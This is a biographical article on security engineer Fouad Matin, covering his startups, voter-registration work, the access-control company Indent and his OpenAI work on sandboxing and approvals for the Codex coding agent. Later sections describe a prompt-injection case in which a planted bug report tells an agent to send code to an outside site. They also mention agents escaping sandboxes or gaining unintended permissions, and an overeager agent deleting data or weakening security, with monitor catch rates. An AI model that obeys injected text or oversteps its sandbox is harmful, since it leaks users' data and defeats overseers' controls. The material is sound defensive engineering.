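# Fouad Matin: career from startups and voter registration to security at OpenAI

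## First companies and voter registration

Fouad Matin is a software engineer and founder who works on security at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Matin earlier co-founded a recruiting startup, a voter-registration nonprofit and Indent, a company whose software controlled which employees could get into which company systems. A biography for a 2026 engineering conference, AI Engineer's *Fouad Matin*, gives the current job title as Cyber Team Lead. The roles run in roughly this order, with dates where public sources supply them:

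- ClassDojo, a classroom app: employee, dates unclear
- Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who build something instead of attending college: by March 2016
- StrongIntro, a recruiting startup: co-founder, in the Winter 2016 batch of the accelerator Y Combinator
- Segment, a customer-data company: one week in 2016, and probably a longer stay afterwards
- VotePlz, a voter-registration nonprofit: co-founder, 2016
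- Help Users Vote, open-source voting prompts for apps: 2018
- Indent: co-founder and chief executive, after VotePlz and before OpenAI
- OpenAI: security team first, then work on AI agents; Cyber Team Lead by 2026

Matin's security work centers on least privilege and AI agents. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the current task. A support engineer who needs to look up one customer's record this afternoon should get access to that record for the afternoon, not permanent access to the whole database. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for example to run code or open web pages. Because an agent acts on real files and networks, someone has to decide which permissions it gets.

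### StrongIntro

StrongIntro helped tech companies hire engineers their employees already knew. Global From Asia's *Tieshun Roquerre*, a short profile of Matin's co-founder, dates the company's start to 2015, when Roquerre dropped out of high school after moving to San Francisco to work as an engineer at Teespring, a custom T-shirt company. Y Combinator, which invests small sums in a large batch of young companies twice a year, accepted StrongIntro the following winter.

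Matin explained the reasoning behind StrongIntro on its page on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software. Matin argued that referrals let a company grow fast without losing its culture, and gave the example of the payments company Stripe, where 70 percent of the team had come through referrals. But employees recommend people from memory, which misses most of their network, and Matin thought referral bonuses did not help. A bonus motivates employees but doesn't help them remember more people. Going through everyone an employee knows, one by one, is thorough but very tedious, so StrongIntro wrote software to do it.

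Y Combinator's *StrongIntro (YC W16) Boosts Employee Referrals for Finding and Hiring Engineers* (2016) describes a service that held a "sourcing party" at the client's office, where its software searched employees' social connections for engineers. Employees then recommended people from the resulting list, which was easier than writing their own. StrongIntro also provided a dedicated recruiter, who helped customize messages to candidates and taught the staff how a good referral program works. The client paid a fee only if it hired one of the referrals.

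By Y Combinator's count, this produced 50 to 100 "warm" candidates for every five employees, or 10 to 20 per employee. The figure comes from an investor promoting a company it had funded, and it counts candidates, not hires. StrongIntro earned money only on hires, so the hiring rate would be more useful, but the announcement does not include it. The announcement lists three clients, Segment, Raise.me and Teespring, and gives a total of "hundreds" of new candidates so far. At 10 to 20 per employee, those could be the contacts of just a few dozen employees, so the operation was still small. It also seems to have grown through the founders' acquaintances, since Teespring had employed Roquerre and Segment soon hired Matin.

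The same announcement lists the Thiel Fellowship among StrongIntro's funders. Roquerre did not receive a Thiel grant until 2019, for a later company, so the Thiel money in StrongIntro was presumably Matin's, and he must have had the fellowship by March 2016.

StrongIntro did not last. Roquerre explained in an essay, excerpted in Changelog's *What I learned going through YC as a 17 year old*, that the founders realized "we needed to build a services business more than a technology business", which they had not set out to do. Software can scan a thousand contacts about as easily as ten, but every new client also needed a party at its office and some of a recruiter's time, and StrongIntro covered those costs until somebody got hired. This is close to how a recruiting agency works. Roquerre did not treat the failure as a disgrace, and wrote that Y Combinator's partners were willing to fund the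 next business too.

Y Combinator's directory entry for StrongIntro still describes both a tool and a service, lists a team of two, and marks the company inactive, but gives no closing date. The company probably closed around the middle of 2016, since Roquerre started a degree at MIT that year and Matin had taken the job at Segment by about September.

### VotePlz

Matin left Segment after a week to help start VotePlz. BuzzFeed News reported on the day of its launch that the nonpartisan nonprofit aimed to register young Americans before the November 2016 presidential election. The other three founders were Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI; Erika Reinhardt, who had just left an engineering job at the satellite company Planet Labs; and Ari Weinstein, a software engineer who had also received a Thiel Fellowship. Y Combinator had backed both StrongIntro and Segment,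 and Founders Pledge's *Erika Reinhardt* lists Reinhardt as a Segment investor.

Altman raised the money, in the "low single digit millions," from tech-industry donors he did not name, and served as a director alongside Reinhardt. About six full-time employees and a handful of part-timers built the first version in three weeks.

Visitors to the site entered their name and address, and VotePlz checked whether they were registered to vote. Ten percent of the people VotePlz surveyed did not know. Those who were not registered could do so online if their state allowed it. Eighteen states did not, according to SFist (2016), and many of the others, including California, required an in-state driver's license, which a young person who had recently moved might lack. Where online registration was not possible, VotePlz mailed people the forms and a stamped envelope for free, which cost it about $1.20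 a person. Altman argued that many states still required a signed form by mail and that most young people no longer owned printers or stamps. The site could also tell users whether they had a right to time off work to vote and, if they did, send their employer an automated message.

Matin told the San Francisco Chronicle, in a remark that SFist picked up, that ordering a ride takes a couple of taps on a phone, and asked, "So why is registering to vote so much more difficult?" Part of the reason is that each state writes its own rules. Reinhardt wanted VotePlz to be the TurboTax of voter registration, after the program that walks Americans through their tax returns. That comparison fits better because TurboTax, unlike a ride company, guides people through a process it can't redesign.

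In the comments on Altman's Product Hunt launch page for VotePlz, Matin responded to problems with both the site's design and the official data and rules it relied on. The birth-date field confused people, so his team was replacing it, and he promised "lots of A/B testing", or comparing two versions of a page, to raise the share of visitors who finished registering. VotePlz also failed to find a registration that one user had just confirmed on a state website. Matin replied that the lookup service had "some oddities" with birth dates and addresses, and offered to sort out the problem individually. A developer who had built registration forms for an affiliate of the US Postal Service warned that most such forms are rejected because there are too many state and local rules to satisfy. It is not known how many VotePlz forms were rejected.

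At launch, Matin was working on a leaderboard that would make a game of urging friends to register. Like StrongIntro, VotePlz tried to reach strangers through people who already knew them. Altman had high hopes for this social side of VotePlz but cautioned, "The chances are slim, these things are always hard". VentureBeat reported that VotePlz later added a sweepstakes with $1 million in prizes, running until November 2, which people entered by checking whether they and their friends or family were registered. They included college scholarships, student debt relief, cash and $20 gift cards.

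BuzzFeed's reporter had doubts about VotePlz. Despite the startup talk, it looked and worked much like existing services such as Vote.org, TurboVote and Rock the Vote. Rock the Vote had a $4.5 million campaign to register two million more people. TurboVote had partnerships with 30 corporations and nonprofits and 260 colleges and universities, and a link on Starbucks cup sleeves. The VotePlz founders were talking about features that did not exist yet. These included subsidized rides to the polls, though Altman was still looking into whether they were legal, and registration by sending in a photo of a driver's license. Brandon Naylor of Democracy Works, which runs TurboVote, pointed out that few secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most states, had been open to license photos. The reporter saw VotePlz as one of the tech industry's civic passion projects, which the reporter thought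 tended to come with many promises and little accountability.

Altman and Reinhardt replied that voter registration is not a zero-sum game, so Rock the Vote loses nothing when VotePlz signs somebody up. Naylor gave them some support, since TurboVote's data indicated that 60 percent of those who sat out the previous presidential election did so because of problems with the process, not apathy. The reply is right, but it answers the charge of duplication only if VotePlz reached people whom the older groups would have missed, and the published numbers don't show whether it did.

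Two articles give different figures for VotePlz's work. On October 24, Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Startups Are Taking on Voting and the U.S. Elections* that VotePlz had registered more than 75,000 voters and helped 200,000 check their status. About a week before the election, Nelson reported in *Want to Vote Early or See Your Ballot?* that it had registered 75,000 and helped 250,000 check their status. Registrations would level off as state deadlines passed, though Nelson may have been repeating an older figure. Neither article explains whether "registered" means that a state accepted the form or only that VotePlz helped someone fill it in.

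If the 75,000 figure is accurate, it is under 4 percent of Rock the Vote's two-million target, but still a fair amount for a staff that size in a couple of months. Mailing forms to all 75,000 people would have cost about $90,000, less than a tenth of the sweepstakes purse, so postage accounted for little of the donors' millions.

### From registration to turnout

In the last weeks before the election, VotePlz turned to getting registered people to the polls. It built an early-voting tool, a polling-place finder and a page that showed users their ballot, including Senate, House and county races and ballot measures. Twilio's *You Got Plans November 8th?* describes how the first two worked. Users entered an address, saw where and when to vote, and could get the details by text message, a service provided by Twilio's charitable arm.

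Matin's role was now to persuade other companies to carry these tools. Less than a week before the election, an appeal signed "Fouad & the VotePlz Team" went out to blogs and tech companies; it survives as a repost on a blog. *How to Help Your Readers Vote Next Week* (Fouad, 2016) noted that more than 20 million registered Americans had not voted in 2012 and that many people did not know they could vote early. It asked companies to put up a banner, with code provided, and to send users a reminder on election day. Matin also mentioned being a first-time voter in a presidential election and returned to the comparison with ordering a ride.

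A longer *Get-out-the-Vote Tech Company Guide*, which listed Matin as the contact for integrating the tools, was more aggressive. It recommended that companies apply social pressure by asking users whether they had voted, marking those who had with a badge or a changed profile picture, and showing everyone else which people in their network had already voted. The guide described this to engineers as "just a boolean field", meaning one yes-or-no entry per user. That is technically accurate, but the guide has no advice on asking users' permission before displaying this personal information or on deleting it afterwards.

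The guide's advice on targeting is less convincing. It recommended concentrating on groups with low turnout, which makes sense if the aim is more voters. It also claimed that a forceful prompt shown only in swing states would raise turnout more than a mild one shown everywhere. A more forceful prompt might well help, but limiting it to swing states is harder to justify as a way to raise turnout. Although a close race makes each vote more likely to decide the result, it does not obviously make a reminder more likely to get someone to vote.

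VotePlz seems to have ended with the election. Founders Pledge describes it as a nonprofit "for the 2016 election", and according to Torre's *Erika Reinhardt*, an unverified online résumé, Reinhardt left in November 2016 to become an engineering director at OpenAI. In October, Kokalitcheva had wondered whether that year's voting startups would continue over the long term. Dan Gillespie, one of 13 contributors listed on Product Hunt's *VotePlz makers* page, later co-founded Indent with Matin.

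Matin probably returned to Segment after the election. AI Engineer lists Segment among Matin's past employers without giving dates, and a biography would be unlikely to include a job that lasted only a week. It is unclear from the public record how long the second stay lasted or what Matin worked on.

### Help Users Vote

By the 2018 midterm elections, Matin was involved in Help Users Vote, which turned the 2016 appeal into software that developers could install. Altman had suggested open-sourcing VotePlz's software so that others could use it under their own names, and Help Users Vote was a modest version of that idea. One of its packages, *@helpusersvote/election-logic*, determines whether an app should show a voting prompt. It was published by the account "fouad". Developers can give it a list of regions, such as San Francisco, and otherwise it assumes the whole United States. A companion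 package, *@helpusersvote/copy*, contains the text of the prompt, either a countdown to election day or a line urging people to check their registration, with a link to Vote.org. Both packages are free to reuse.

AI Engineer also credits Matin with polling-place and ballot tools developed with Vote.org, and calls them "privacy-conscious" without explaining how. Looking up a polling place requires an address, which a server may then keep. In the two packages' published examples, an app passes in a region or a type of message but never a user's name or address, so a company could show the prompt without sharing anything about the person who sees it. That is much more careful than the badges of 2016, but it covers only the prompts. How the lookup tools handled addresses remains unclear.

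BuzzFeed had named Vote.org among the sites that VotePlz resembled. Product Hunt's *Vote.org* page describes a nonprofit that wants 100 percent turnout and lets people register, check their status or request an absentee ballot. Vote.org had also gone through Y Combinator, in the summer of 2016. Two years later, Matin was no longer running a separate registration site, and the Help Users Vote code sent other companies' users to Vote.org.

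## Indent and temporary access to company systems

Matin was already testing the idea for Indent while working on the 2018 voting tools, according to the biography published with *Getting the Basics Right in Cloud Security with Fouad Matin*, a February 2023 interview on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud. The biography describes the polling-place and ballot tools as using client-side encryption, in which the user's device scrambles data before sending it. This helps explain the "privacy-conscious" label, but not how a server could find the polling place for an address it can't read.

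Matin ran Indent with his co-founder, Dan Gillespie. Indent sold software for on-demand access to company systems. Employees requested a permission when they needed it for a task, someone responsible approved it, and the software removed it after a set time.

### Why companies leave permissions switched on

Matin thought people had too much access largely because getting access was so slow. In *Nobody Should Have Production Access*, he described engineers who wait so long for permission to use production, the live systems that customers depend on, that they don't want to give it up afterwards. In *Least Privilege in Practice*, he and Gillespie called this "access hoarding" and blamed it on the work of finding an approver and chasing a reply, and on not knowing where the request stood. They wanted the secure way of doing something to be the fastest, because people will use an insecure way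 if it is faster.

Companies also give new engineers too much access. Nobody knows exactly which permissions a new engineer will need, so the company copies the last one's, usually full access to production. Some companies try to fix this with two roles, one that can only read and one that can make changes. But important work keeps requiring the second role, and eventually everyone has it. Matin called this "faking least privilege", since the company officially limits access but its staff are all administrators.

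One stolen password can then expose the whole company, and it is hard to tell ordinary work from misuse. Matin's example was an engineer who logs in to production at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, perhaps to deal with an outage or perhaps just out of curiosity. In the 2023 interview on Screaming in the Cloud, Matin blamed most breaches on companies failing at the basics and argued that they should store customer data as cautiously as they would hazardous waste.

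The evidence for this diagnosis is mostly anecdotal. Matin drew on working at Segment and on conversations with hundreds of engineering and security leaders, but published no figures on how often slow approvals lead to excess access, and was also selling a product to fix the problem. A conference abstract, *Working Towards Least Privilege in the Cloud* (2023), also describes least privilege as painful to reach but emphasizes a different difficulty. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has more than 15,000 permissions. Amazon bundles them into 1,187 ready-made policies that average 91 permissions each, and 14 popular policies grant more than 1,000. A company that approves requests in seconds will still grant far too much access if people request one of those 14. Fast approvals reduce hoarding, but someone still has to work out which permissions a task needs.

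Before Indent, Segment's security team had built Access Service, an internal tool that gave engineers temporary permissions for cloud systems. Matin credited the tool and pitched Indent to companies that couldn't spare the people to build their own.

### A request for production logs

In *Indent raises $5.6m for on-demand access control*, Matin and Gillespie gave the example of an engineer who needs to see a production server's logs, the running record of what the server does. Engineers read logs to find out why something broke.

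An administrator has to set this up first. Indent's *Production Access*, a setup guide, tells customers to create a group in their identity provider, the service that handles employee logins, and to let only that group into production. The administrator also chooses who will review requests. Engineers are not in the group by default, so a thief who steals one engineer's password can't immediately use it to get into production. The weakness is that everyone added to the group gets all its permissions, so an engineer who only needs to read logs will also be able to change the servers if the group allows both.

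If the site goes down at 1 a.m., an engineer can type /access in Slack, a workplace chat app, select the group and give a reason. The engineer doesn't have to wait in a ticket queue or search for the right person to ask. The reason can later answer Matin's question about the Saturday login, although an engineer in a hurry may write only "debugging", which explains little.

Indent then messages a reviewer in Slack. Because the reviewer may be asleep, customers could have Indent automatically approve anyone on call for emergencies. That gets the site fixed sooner, but no second person reviews the request, so a thief using the on-call engineer's account would get in just as fast. Slack also becomes a target, because someone who takes over a reviewer's account there may be able to approve requests. Okta's *Securing Your Communication Tools* warns customers that Okta's own chat-based approvals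 create "a new security perimeter".

If a human does review the request, they see who wants access, to what and why, and set a time limit. This should stop unjustified requests, but only if the reviewer reads them. Matin and Gillespie's launch post described managers stuck in meetings who lack context and act as a "rubber stamp" so their team can keep working. Indent put the relevant information in the request, which helps reviewers who don't know enough to decide but not those who aren't paying attention. One engineering director, in a review on G2's *Indent* page, liked being able to approve access by phone from anywhere. A phone also makes it easy to tap "approve" without thinking, a problem Matin later faced again with AI agents.

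Once the reviewer approves, Indent adds the engineer to the group, and the engineer can read the logs. For any period longer than 15 minutes, Indent sends a warning five minutes before the end, then removes the engineer from the group. This is the best protection against hoarding access because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to give it back. But removal can't undo anything done with the access, and any copy of the logs on the engineer's laptop stays there. The time limit can also be long. An example on Indent's home page showed a 12-hour approval, which would give a thief enough time to use the access.

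Indent recorded who asked for access, who approved it, what the permission was for, how long it lasted and when it ended. An auditor could use these records to check that the company followed its own rules. But they did not show what the engineer did with the access, so a company would also need the server's own records. Indent would also miss any access granted some other way. Matin and Gillespie therefore advised keeping exceptions to a minimum and making none for executives, because a thief can do more damage with an executive's account.

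Matin later relaxed the rule for this example. In *Indent for AI Products*, he recommended giving all engineers permanent read-only access to production, including logs, and requiring them to request permission only to log in to a server or change something. This is more practical, since engineers look at logs all the time, but it fits less well with treating customer data as hazardous waste, because logs often contain such data.

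### How Indent connected to other systems

In 2020, before Indent's public launch, Matin and Gillespie discussed its architecture on the Software Engineering Daily podcast episode *Access Control Management with Fouad Matin and Dan Gillespie*. According to the episode's summary, employees could request access through Indent, which also kept a history of who had access to what.

Indent managed access by changing the membership of groups in an identity provider, such as Okta or Google, and relied on other systems to grant or deny access based on those groups. Small connectors called webhooks passed the changes along. This let Indent control access to many products without building separate access controls for each. Keeper (2023), which makes a password manager, described one such arrangement. A group in Okta or Microsoft's Azure corresponded to a team in Keeper, so an employee who joined the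 group through Indent could open that team's records. Employees could also ask for permanent access there, so customers could use Indent without adopting its main idea, temporary access.

Indent integrated with Boundary, a HashiCorp product that controls connections to servers. HashiCorp's *Indent* page lists integrations with the free open-source version and the hosted one, and advertises "time-bound production access in seconds". Indent also supported AWS and Google Cloud, and offered Azure support to early testers.

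The main drawback of this design was that Indent itself needed extensive permissions. Software that can add anyone to the production group is nearly as valuable to an attacker as production itself. Indent limited some of the risk by giving people access tokens (codes that prove who is making a request) that lasted less than 24 hours. Programs got a long-lived token to exchange for short-lived ones, so Indent still had to keep some of the standing access it was built to eliminate.

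### Funding and customers

Zhao (2024), in *OpenAI quietly recruited the security team invested by Altman*, reports that Indent was founded in 2018 and announced its funding on December 21, 2021. Matin and Gillespie said they had spent three years on research and development with IT and security teams. They had raised a $5.6 million seed round led by Shardul Shah of Index Ventures, Kevin Mahaffey of the security company Lookout, and Swift Ventures.

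The smaller investors included Sam Altman, Matin's co-founder at VotePlz; Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook; and Gerhard Eschelbeck, a former security chief of Google. Stamos and Eschelbeck's investments suggest that they took the problem seriously, though not that Indent had solved it. Gillespie had been the first person outside Google to manage releases of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Gillespie's previous company had gone through the same Y Combinator batch as StrongIntro.

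According to Screaming in the Cloud, Indent's customers by 2023 included the payments company Modern Treasury, the developer companies Vercel and PlanetScale, and HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws. The scheduling company Reclaim used Indent for access to its production systems and said Indent made security audits less of "a drag".

Indent had ten reviews on G2, a site for business software, with an average of 4.9 stars out of 5. One startup, the kind of customer Matin had in mind, wrote that it lacked the resources to build its own access system. Another customer wrote in April 2024 that the emergency workflow let staff get access without opening it up to everyone. Ten voluntary reviews are weak evidence of what customers as a whole thought, and Indent's revenue and total number of customers are not public.

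### First work on AI security

Indent turned its attention to AI companies in 2023, and its posts for them appear to be Matin's first published work on AI security. *Indent for AI Products* applied Indent's existing argument to these companies, which had to control who could reach the machines running a model, the customer data used to adapt it, and the code and prompts that instructed it. Matin wanted to keep these permissions separate because an engineer who needs to restart a server has no reason to see what customers have asked the model.

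The AI infrastructure company Gantry was a customer. Its co-founder Vicki Cheung said that Indent had made it more secure without slowing it down.

In March 2024, Matin wrote about theft in a post for Indent, *The million dollar AI engineering problem*. The post was mainly about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company may spend millions of dollars to produce them, but they are stored in files that someone can copy. Matin wrote that companies often kept their training data in shared cloud storage that every employee could open. The post recommended giving access only to the machines that needed it, monitoring downloads and making people justify their requests. Matin thought even a company with fewer than ten people should ask for a reason, especially if it was spending half its seed money on training a model.

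Matin's main example was Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had meant to give full access to a limited set of researchers, but someone leaked the model on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. The incident shows how easily weights leak, but it makes a weaker case for Indent's product, because Meta already made people request access, and revoking an approved person's permission doesn't delete the weights they have downloaded. Matin's advice to restrict the files to particular machines addresses this better than a time limit does.

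Indent also built a way to require human approval before an ordinary program or AI agent took a sensitive action, such as deleting a project. A developer added a line of code before the action. When the program reached that line, it stopped and sent a request to a reviewer in Slack. It checked for an answer every two seconds, continued if the reviewer approved, and reported an error if not. Rules set in advance could approve some requests automatically.

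A related package, Indent's ApprovalKit, came with an example chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its suggested uses included transferring money, deploying code and running expensive database queries. The approval rules were sensibly deterministic, so the same request would get the same treatment however persuasive the model's explanation was. But the check covered only actions that a developer had set to require approval, so an agent with another way to delete a project could do so without approval.

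An undated waitlist for a product called Indent Complete also included "AI decision safety" in Indent's mission. The wording closely matches Matin's earlier descriptions of the company. It is unclear whether the product ever came out.

### Closure and the move to OpenAI

The Indent team announced the company's closure in a notice on its website, calling it "the very hard decision". Customers could make requests until noon Pacific time on July 15, 2024, and view their audit logs until July 19, after which Indent would start deleting data. The notice doesn't give a reason for the closure or mention a buyer.

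The indent.com address was later used for an AI coding product, which Indent's *Your team's new AI software engineer* page advertises as able to write code, run tests and fix its own errors. There is no evidence that Matin was involved, and another company could have taken over the address and name without taking over the original business.

Matin announced his move to OpenAI on X on May 23, 2024, while Indent was winding down. Zhao guessed that OpenAI would very likely absorb all of Indent, but no public document shows that OpenAI bought the company. Altman, the head of OpenAI, was already an investor in Indent, which makes the move unsurprising.

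Accounts also differ on which team Matin joined. Zhao, citing the Indent team's posts on X, named Preparedness, the OpenAI group that assesses dangerous capabilities in new models, while AI Engineer named the security team. The security team is more likely, since Zhao reported that Matin would oversee security work and described the job as involving customer data.

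## Safeguards for AI agents that run code

In *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June, Matin (2025) recalled joining OpenAI's security team after running a startup for about six years. This confirms which team Matin joined, but not exactly when Matin started after announcing the move in May 2024.

By the time of the talk, Matin had moved to Agent Robustness and Control, a new team that was still hiring. The team was part of post-training, the stage at which OpenAI further trains a model that has already learned from large amounts of data, for example to follow instructions and use tools. This put Matin close to both the people who shape how a model behaves and those who build the limits around it. The date of the move is not public.

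Matin had spent the previous couple of months working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One version ran inside ChatGPT, on OpenAI's computers. The other, Codex CLI, was open source and ran on the user's computer.

In April 2025, Matin published releases of Codex CLI, started its changelog and wrote its templates for reporting bugs, according to *Commit graph*, a mirrored log of changes to the code. Over the following days, according to the same log, Matin added a command that shows users what has changed in their files. Matin also helped make Codex CLI work with other companies' models, and fixed a failure that affected organizations that don't let OpenAI keep their data. Codex CLI had relied on OpenAI to store the conversation, and Matin's change stored it on the user's side instead. Another developer, Michael Bolin, did much of the early work on which folders the sandbox would let Codex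 change.

### From what agents can do to what they may do

Matin opened the talk by predicting that every AI agent will eventually run code, even if it wasn't built for programming. AI companies were training their models to be good at code, and a short program is often the quickest way to do other kinds of tasks. Matin gave the example of answering a question about an image. OpenAI's o1 model could only reason about the image as supplied, while the later o3 could write code to crop it or extract its text, and did so without being asked. Matin admitted to thinking, when first joining OpenAI, that code was just for software engineering.

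"Every" is probably too strong, since a company can still build an agent that only looks up orders. But the picture example shows that users can't always tell from their question whether answering it will involve running a program.

Developers had also begun to build agents differently. Earlier agents needed a lot of ordinary software around the model to classify the task, load the right tools, check whether the work was finished and pass the result to another model for the reply. Matin thought developers could now drop most of this software and let one model choose its tools and run code when needed. Security engineers call this remote code execution and normally work hard to prevent it.

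Models like o3 and o4-mini were reliable enough that Matin now saw two constraints, what a model could do and what people should let it do. The second was much like the question Indent had dealt with for employees.

Matin's main worries were prompt injection and data leaks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. If the agent can also see private code, it may send that code to a stranger. An agent can also do harm by mistake, for example by installing a malicious package (a bundle of other people's code) or writing code with a security hole. It may also gain permissions that nobody meant to give it, or escape its sandbox, the restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses its code can reach.

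Training a model to recognize hostile text does little about the model's own mistakes. Limiting what the agent can do on its computer helps with both, which is a good reason to start with the sandbox, as Matin did. He linked these safeguards to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous model capabilities, and thought companies that adopt coding agents should consider the safeguards too.

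### The sandbox

Matin preferred to sandbox an agent by giving it a separate computer. Codex in ChatGPT works in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's machines, then produces a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a developer can inspect before adding them to the real code. Matin called this "practically as safe as you can get". If the agent deletes the wrong file, it deletes a copy, and the developer's laptop is unaffected.

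The extra work is mostly in setup. A new container lacks the packages a project depends on and access to the systems the work requires. Someone has to supply both, and each extra permission makes the container less isolated.

Codex CLI works directly on the user's files, so it relies on limits enforced by the operating system. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system for restricting programs. The Codex policy denies everything by default and allows only the actions the work needs. Documentation for Seatbelt is hard to find, so the team used OpenAI's models to research examples and borrowed heavily from the sandbox in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome.

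On Linux, the team combined two built-in features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock controls which files a program can reach, and seccomp blocks its requests to the operating system for network access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*).

Codex CLI got its Linux sandbox later than its Mac one. It launched without a sandbox on Linux, and a contributor had to correct the project's instructions to make this clear. Matin, a maintainer of the project, soon announced that the team would rewrite Codex CLI in the programming language Rust. Techzine reported that his four reasons included better sandboxing and easier installation. heise online's *Security and performance* also lists speed, though it gives his name as "Martin Fouad".

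Matin described a "full-auto" mode in which Codex CLI could read and write files only in the folder where the user had started it, and could use the network only through commands the user had approved. Within those limits, it could run a project's tests repeatedly without asking. OpenAI's later documentation describes a default limit on where Codex can write, but not the same limit on where it can read. This matters less when the network is off, because an agent that reads a private file can't send it anywhere.

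A sandbox can block legitimate work. In Codex CLI's first week, the Mac version stopped the Go programming language from writing temporary files to a folder that the rules allowed. macOS translated the folder's path into another form before checking it, so the path no longer matched the rule. A contributor fixed this by translating the paths in the rules too.

Still, users without a sandbox may be worse off even if they care only about convenience. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let Codex run without restrictions. With a sandbox, they can leave the agent to work unsupervised because the harm it can do is limited.

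### Limits on internet access

Matin considered internet access the most likely route for prompt injection and data leaks. Turning it off prevents the agent from reading hostile text on the web or sending private data out. However, the agent also can't read online documentation or install packages, which programmers do routinely.

A day or two before the talk, OpenAI had released a compromise that let users of Codex in ChatGPT turn on internet access but restrict it to a list of allowed sites. Users could also restrict the type of request, such as by letting the agent fetch a page but not submit anything to it. The settings page included a warning about the risks.

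To show why the list mattered, Matin described a user who asks Codex to fix a bug and links to the bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can write a bug report on a public project, and this one contains an instruction to send the latest code change to an unrelated website. Codex's training encourages it to do exactly what it is told, so it may follow that instruction while fixing the bug, and the user may not notice.

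Matin said OpenAI was working on training the model to resist such instructions and flag suspicious text, but he regarded a limit in the surrounding system as the most "authoritative control". The model has to judge whose instructions it is reading, and a well-written bug report may fool it. A network rule only compares the address with a list. If the unrelated website isn't on the list, the request fails even if the model follows the bug report's instructions.

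I find this argument convincing for data leaks, but less so for prompt injection in general.

The list doesn't keep out the hostile text in this example because the text is on GitHub, which most programmers would include. A network rule also wouldn't stop the agent from following an instruction to damage the code it is working on. Matin therefore wanted the model trained to refuse such instructions, with the network rule as a backup for when it doesn't.

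### Human review

Matin called keeping humans in control one of the strongest protections. People can approve an action before the agent takes it, or review the agent's changes before merging them into the codebase.

The second check covers a risk that the sandbox can't. An agent may add an obscure package, or one whose name differs by a single character from the intended one. The package may do no harm in the sandbox, but the company will later run the same code on systems with far more access. Matin suggested connecting the agent to Socket, a service that looks for suspicious packages. The agent can use Socket as it works, or the surrounding software can run the check after the agent finishes. The second option is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent to start the check.

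Agents write so much code that people struggle to review it all, and Matin acknowledged that nobody wants to keep clicking "approve". It is impractical for an agent to ask permission every time it lists the files in a folder, but reckless for it never to ask. Indent had the same problem with managers who approved requests without reading them.

Matin had already faced this choice in Codex CLI's first week. Its default mode was supposed to ask before running any command, but it didn't ask before running those it classed as safe. A contributor reported this as a security flaw and changed the code so that it always asked. Matin reversed the change about ten hours later. He recorded no reason in the log, but the decision fits the view in the talk. The reversal also meant that the program asked less often than its documentation had led users to expect.

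Matin wanted people to concentrate on actions with serious consequences. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, had a list of sensitive sites, an AI monitor that looked for risky actions, and a "watch mode" that made sure a person was supervising. Matin thought such monitors were valuable but "not quite there yet", because they couldn't offer the certainty of a fixed rule. AI tools for reviewing code were also useful, but they were no substitute for a human reviewer.

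### What OpenAI had changed by 2026

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how the company's own staff use the agent. It names no individual authors, so Matin's part in it is unclear. OpenAI still ran Codex in a sandbox with limited network access. Codex could reach expected sites but not blocked ones, and it needed approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches used OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the chance that it will read hostile text.

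According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex still used Seatbelt on Macs, but on Linux it now used seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer. The old full-auto option still worked for unattended runs, but it produced a warning. The cloud version could use the network to install packages during setup, then went offline by default before the agent started work. It also removed any passwords and keys needed for setup, so the agent never had them.

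OpenAI also let some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those for viewing pull requests and reading the logs of running systems. This resembled Matin's later advice at Indent about human engineers.

Administrators could now impose these limits on everyone in a company. Matin had written an early version of this feature, *add(core): managed config*, which let a company's settings override those of individual users. OpenAI still honors the sandbox and approval settings from that older format. In October 2025, Matin also added a command that lets developers run a program inside the sandbox to see how it behaves. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, records this addition.

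The biggest change was OpenAI's use of Auto-review, in which a second AI agent, instead of a person, decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that frequent approval requests had become a security risk. Some users switched off the sandbox. Others wrote rules so broad that they allowed almost anything, or approved commands they didn't understand. This is good evidence for Matin's complaint about constant prompts.

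Auto-review made Codex stop for a human about 200 times less often. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so a person had to step in only three times.

The loss of safety is harder to estimate. In artificial tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of harmful actions by an overeager agent, such as deleting something permanently or weakening security. It stopped 99.3 percent of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2 percent when the test included more categories, such as destructive deletion. Trębacz and colleagues thought most of those extra misses were not serious. They did not report how human reviewers would do on the same cases, and a tired person clicking through hundreds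 of requests might well have missed more.

OpenAI had therefore moved away from Matin's 2025 position that AI review can't replace a person, at least for routine approvals, but it had not abandoned the reasoning behind that position. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead Auto-review, and did not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also never checks what Codex does inside the sandbox, so the fixed limits still have to contain most of the agent's work.

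OpenAI's security staff had detailed logs to help them deal with problems the limits missed. Unlike Indent's records, these logs covered the agent's actions as well as approval decisions. They also included the user's request and any blocked connections. After a security alert, another AI agent examined the logs, and the security team reviewed its analysis to distinguish harmless mistakes from real threats.

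## Cyber capabilities and access for defenders

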